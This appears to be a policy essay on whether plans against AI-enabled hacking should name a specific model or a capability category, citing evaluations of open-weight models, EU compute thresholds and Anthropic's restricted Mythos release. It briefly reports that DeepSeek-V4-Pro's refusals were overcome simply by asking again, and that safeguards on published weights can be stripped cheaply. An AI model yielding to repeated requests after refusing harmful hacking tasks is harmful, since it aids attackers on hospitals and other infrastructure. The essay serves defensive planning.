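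Customers usually can't keep running a closed model after its developer retires it, because only the developer and its partners have the weights. To measure how this affects research on language, Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and compared the models named in them with the companies' official retirement dates. By June 2026, developers had shut down or announced the retirement of at least one model version used in 71.6% of the papers. The number of affected papers had nearly tripled since late 2025.

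Some deprecated models still work, so experiments in some of the 71.6% of papers can still be repeated. But 34.3% of the papers had used at least one model that was no longer available. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they had used from the three companies had been shut down.

The true figures are probably higher. Dong and colleagues could match only 17,829 of the papers to models with known dates, often because the others gave just a product name such as "ChatGPT". Of the matched papers, 83% included a deprecated model. Only 14% of all mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

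Dong and colleagues cite a study by Angermeir and others of 85 papers that relied on OpenAI's models. None could be fully reproduced, and deprecated models were one of several causes. Open weights solve the problem of deprecation if someone keeps a copy, but researchers still have to record which version they used. For example, "Kimi K2" could mean the original from July 2025 or the September update.

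## Should a plan name one model or a category of capability?

A plan that takes more than a few months to carry out should usually name a capability category, meaning all present and future models that can do a specified task to a specified standard. One example is "open-weight models that can take over a given test network in at least five of ten attempts". A plan should name a single model when it depends on something only that model has, such as its licence. Even a plan that names a category has to refer to particular models, because testing them is the only way to find out whether any model meets the standard yet.

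### The argument for categories

Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals from attackers who use Kimi K3, and the work will take 18 months. The government should plan for K3's dangerous ability, rather than for K3 alone, if newer models with the same ability will arrive before the work ends, nobody can recall the weights of any of these models, and the same defences work against them all. Under those conditions, a plan for K3 alone would soon need replacing.

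The longer a plan runs, the more likely it is that a larger open model will be released before it ends. At the recent pace, the chance of such a release is about 90% within 18 months but only about 3% within a week. Someone who needs a week to test K3 can therefore safely name it in the plan.

Successors are less certain to share the ability. In June 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest general-purpose open model, but the smaller GLM-5.2 was better at hacking. Developers can also try to remove an ability. Maier reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, before it published the weights.

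For a defender, though, one capable successor is enough to cause trouble. At the recent pace, the lead among open models would change about seven times in 18 months. If each new leader independently had a 30% chance of having the ability, the chance that at least one of the seven had it would be 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The true chance would be lower if developers tend to fail at the same things. But developers don't coordinate what they hold back, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

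The premise that nobody can recall published weights is the most secure of the four. AISI notes that users can strip out a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. Licences offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were put to Chinese military use despite licences prohibiting it. A government could order hosting companies to drop a model, and for one as large as K3 this would cut off most users, but not those with their own hardware. Still, the permanence of weights alone doesn't favour planning for categories, because defences against K3 also stay useful if K3 never disappears.

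Only some measures work against every model. Repairing a flaw stops all models from using it, and good backups help a hospital recover from an attack with any of them. Closing a user's account works only against hosted models. A stronger model may get past defences that stopped a weaker one. The best closed models gained full control through about half of the software flaws on which K3 failed. A plan for a category must therefore prepare for what open models will be able to do by the time the work is finished, and today's best closed models are the most useful guide to that.

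### "Moonshot's Red Queen"

The essay *Moonshot's Red Queen* appeared in July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3. It argues that AI companies can no longer base their safety decisions on the capabilities of a single model. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview since April because of its hacking ability. Restricting access makes sense if nobody else can offer the ability in the meantime. The essay proposes that companies instead ask how they would act if they expected each new capability to be public in two months.

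On this view, keeping a model from the public can do harm if it also keeps the model from defenders who will soon face a similar one. A restricted programme might work for 100 companies but, according to the essay, probably not for 10,000. Government restrictions on a named model are also limited by the arrival of similar models. The US export ban on Claude Fable 5, imposed over its hacking ability, helps only as long as America's rivals have no alternative. In fields such as biology, where a capability may help attackers more than defenders, the essay suggests controlling physical materials instead.

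The essay overestimated K3. It discusses the prospect of an "open weights Mythos", but six days later the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found K3 far behind the best closed models at hacking. The essay did say that K3 was probably weaker at tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

An open model reached that level a few months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5, which is closed. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June.

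The essay's two-month figure was therefore too low, but its main argument holds up well. A plan based on K3's July test results would have been badly out of date by November, even though the size record had not changed.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers the best models at any given time, which few organisations can train because the cost keeps rising. A fixed-capability target covers one ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reproducing a given ability falls quickly, and the hardware needed often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its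 spread to everyone else an "adaptation buffer".

Toner concludes that trying indefinitely to keep a fixed ability from spreading would require watching more and more people, with less and less success. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. Published weights have no comparable bottleneck. The hardware needed to run K3 is a partial bottleneck, but it matters less each time a smaller model catches up.

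The alternative is to use the buffer to prepare. In cybersecurity, Toner suggests warning the operators of critical infrastructure and helping them change their practices, building the best models' skills into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from large attacks. Against biological threats, governments could screen orders for key materials, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. None of these measures depends on which model an attacker uses, though Toner offers them as illustrations, not expert recommendations.

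*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly recommends adaptation to complement measures that change what AI systems can do. Toner also supports some delay in openly releasing the most capable models, because the delay lengthens the buffer. Forecasting an ability earlier also lengthens the buffer, because people can start preparing sooner.

The buffer may still be too short. Changing the practices of thousands of infrastructure operators could take years, and several new threats could arrive together. A new technique could also suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems escaped human control.

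### The case for naming a model

Nobody can test a category of capability directly. AISI and CAISI could measure K3's hacking ability because K3 was a specific model they could run. A plan that ignores such results is mostly guesswork.

Models in the same category can also differ in how much an attack costs and whether they refuse to help. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lagged behind closed models by similar amounts in AISI's July tests, but one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford almost 40 times as many attempts with V4-Pro on the same budget. V4-Pro refused some tasks at first, but asking again got past the refusals. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

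Other properties are even harder to predict from a model's category. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The licence, the developer's country and the hardware required also depend on the specific model. For example, K3 and V4-Pro are both very large open-weight models from China, but the revenue limit in K3's licence applies only to K3 and models released on the same terms.

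The strongest practical objection to categories is that they are often vague. If a plan takes effect when "dangerous open models" exist, officials can always decide that the latest one doesn't qualify. A trigger such as "when Moonshot publishes K3's weights" is much clearer, because everyone could see that this happened on 27 July.

A category of capability can be as clear a trigger as a named model if the plan specifies the test, the pass mark, the resources each model gets and who runs the test. One possible standard is five successes in ten attempts at AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", with 100 million tokens per attempt. The best closed models had met this standard by July 2026, but K3 had not.

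These results also show why a plan should have two triggers. Preparation should start when any model, open or closed, meets the standard, and the defences should be in place by the time an open-weight model does. This works only if someone keeps running the same test. If testers replace the old network with harder ones, nobody will know when an open model passes.

The models still differ in price, language and licence, but these differences matter much more to someone choosing a model than to someone defending against all of them. A hospital's security team, for example, has to defend against attackers who use K3 whether or not they comply with its licence.

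### Where to draw the boundary

A false positive is a model that falls inside the boundary but lacks the ability in question, and a false negative is one that falls outside but has it. The table uses real models, and the ability differs by row because no single test covers every model.

| Boundary | Example of a rule | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least 1 trillion | Switch-C, which Google trained only to fill in missing words | GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June 2026, with 753 billion |
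| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | Llama 3.1 405B, if the aim is to find models as capable as Kimi K2 | Kimi K2, which took about a twelfth as much compute as Llama but scores higher |
| Benchmark score | Within 10 points of Claude Opus 4.6 on a public programming test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was 5 points behind on that test but 16 behind on a private one | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, if an 80% pass mark on financial exams applies without tools: it scores 73.1% without them and 91.5% with them |
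| Demonstrated ability | One full takeover of a simulated network | K3, if the aim is to find models that can reliably take over a network: it succeeded once in ten attempts | V4-Pro on the tasks it first refused, if testers had recorded each refusal as a failure |

Parameter counts are a less accurate measure of capability than training compute, benchmarks or demonstrations, but they are the easiest to check. Özcan and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for capability that still has some value. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, so a compute threshold can apply before a model exists. Benchmarks and demonstrations are closer to what a planner wants to know, but they need a finished model, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

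A false positive might lead a developer to spend a few weeks on unnecessary testing, while a false negative can leave defenders unprepared for a model that nobody can withdraw. It is therefore sensible to use a low threshold of size or compute to decide which models to test, and then use the test results to decide what to do. Models below the threshold still need occasional checks, because small models keep catching up with larger ones.

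### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act combines several of these boundaries. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such models are classed as posing "systemic risk", which carries extra duties. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria for such decisions, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute.

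Dividing the threshold by six times a model's active parameters gives the amount of training text at which the model would pass it:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion |
| MiniMax M4 | 66 billion | 25 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 51 trillion |

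Llama, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, is far above the threshold. K2's training took an estimated 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold, and the further training that produced K2.5 raised the total to only about 5.9 × 10²⁴. If K3 had been trained on the same number of tokens as K2, its initial training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold, so K3 would probably have passed it even then.

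According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not among the most capable or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The presumption of systemic risk is therefore a first test, and errors in either direction can be corrected.

The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts developers of open models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Developers outside the EU may also be excused from appointing a representative there. Developers of open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. None of the exemptions apply if the model has systemic risk.

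K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemptions even if it were below the threshold, because its licence restricts commercial use. K2's licence is looser, but its naming requirement could also be a problem. K2 came out three weeks before the obligations began, so Moonshot has until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then, K2 will be more than two years old, and Moonshot will have stopped hosting it over 14 months earlier.

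Under the rules for further training, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. If K3 took at least 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is at least 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company could therefore train K3 further with as much compute as Moonshot used for all of K2's initial training, without taking on those duties. The amount of compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, and removing safeguards can take very little compute.

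A deeper problem is that the law defines its target relative to the frontier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under a strict reading, an open model that is always five months behind would never have them, even if it could do everything that had made people worry about a closed model five months earlier. In Toner's terms, the definition is a frontier target, while protecting hospitals from a particular kind of attack is a fixed-capability target.

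This makes it hard to say which way the threshold should move. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold reflects technology from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. No single number can both follow the frontier, which would require raising the threshold, and keep catching a fixed ability, which would require lowering it because developers need less compute each year to reach the same level.

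Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It could stop companies from offering a hosted model but could not recall published weights, so evaluating an open model is much more useful before release than after.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

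Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

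The decision to restrict access applied to one model, but the defensive work was meant to protect against any model with similar capabilities, since attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw whichever model they use. In the announcement quoted in *Moonshot's Red Queen*, Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety.

If K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos Preview, defenders had about seven months to prepare, from the announcement until the weights came out in early November. This is at the short end of scaling01's forecast of 7 to 12 months. The seven months is an estimate because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with the newer Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview.

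Restricting access accounts for only part of that time. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. For the next five months, attackers could use such a model only through a company that could monitor them and block their requests. The restriction may also have slowed open developers, some of whom appear to train on the outputs of public closed models.

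Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of those flaws (6%) had a confirmed fix.

That figure came too early to be a fair test. Researchers usually give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, as Anthropic explained in its first progress update, and 22 May was only 45 days after the programme began. The 90 days for flaws reported by then would have ended by 20 August, eleven weeks before the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

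Later figures are better but still low. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public records after five months. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, about a quarter of the number of flaws it had already reported by May. VulnCheck could not reproduce this total from the records, which were also inconsistent. One list had 82 entries from the main public catalogue of software flaws and another had 70. Even a complete set of fixes would protect only the users who installed them.

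It is also unclear how much of a head start Mythos Preview gave. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it was better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Ho reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other models, keeping Mythos Preview from them would have delayed the exploits more than the discoveries.

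The programme was still worthwhile, because fixes last longer than any model's lead. But seven months was not enough to finish the work, so a similar programme should fund repairs as well as the search. If the programme had waited for an open model with Mythos-level ability, defenders would have had no head start.

### Choosing a model to run privately

A hospital might want to summarise patient records on its own machines. It expects to spend six months buying and testing a system, then use it for three years. Larger and better models will almost certainly appear in that time. Unlike a defender, the hospital can ignore them, because its own copy will keep working.

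The hospital should name an exact version, such as "K2.6, as published on 20 April 2026", because it needs to know how that version handles the hospital's records in every language its patients use. CAISI's findings on K2 Thinking show why a good result in English isn't enough. Test results for one version would not automatically apply to its successor, even if both had the same number of parameters.

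Part of the plan should still describe a category of capability. The hospital can write down the accuracy, speed, privacy and licence terms it needs, keep the test questions, and accept any future model that passes. If the plan names only K2.6, the hospital may have to start again when it wants a replacement. At the recent pace, Moonshot would release about 16 Kimi models in three years. Testing all of them would be wasteful, so the hospital could run its tests once a year, or when it finds a problem that a newer model might solve.

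Hardware should be a separate decision because it lasts longer than a model stays ahead of its competitors. Four B300 accelerators can run K2.6, but K3 needs at least eight. If the hospital buys eight in case it wants K3 later, it may pay for twice the hardware it ever uses. A 27-billion-parameter model that passes the same tests could run on one good laptop. The smaller model is the better choice unless K2.6 does much better on the hospital's own records.

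### A decision rule

The plan's author should first write down the property that the plan depends on. If likely successors won't share it, the plan should name the model and its exact version. If they will, the choice depends on the plan's lead time and on how often successors arrive. A plan should name a category if

(1 − e^(−lead time ÷ mean tenure)) × cost of redoing the plan > extra cost of planning for a category

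The part in brackets is the chance that at least one successor arrives before the plan is complete. Mean tenure is the right figure for a plan that depends on which open model is largest, but a plan that depends on which is most capable should use the mean time between changes of the lead. The table shows the longest plans that should still name one model, using the recent averages of 7.8 months for the largest open model and 2.4 months for the most capable one.

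| Extra cost of a category, as a share of redoing the plan | Limit if the largest model matters | Limit if the most capable model matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 days | 8 days |
| 20% | 53 days | 16 days |
| 50% | 164 days | 51 days |

A one-week test of K3 falls within all of these limits. An 18-month programme to protect hospitals far exceeds them, so it should name a category. The hospital buying a summarising system should name a version, however long its plan takes, because the plan depends on test results that don't apply to later versions.

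The formula assumes that a plan has to be redone at most once, so it understates the case for categories in long plans. Its accuracy also depends on the estimates of tenure, which come from a handful of releases. If successors took twice as long to arrive, all the limits would double.

The rule is least reliable when nobody knows whether successors will share the property. K3's July tests, for example, couldn't show how much further training would improve its hacking. If a mistake would be very harmful, the plan should assume that an ability will spread until there is good evidence that it won't. The rule also fails if a stronger successor defeats the planned defences, even when the plan names the right category.

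A plan that names the right category can still finish too late. Open models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so an 18-month programme that starts when a closed model first shows an ability will finish 11 to 14 months after an open model has it. To finish in time, the programme would have to start that much earlier, based on a forecast. If no forecast is good enough to justify the cost, the plan should start with the quickest measures, such as making backups and fixing the flaws that attackers are already using.
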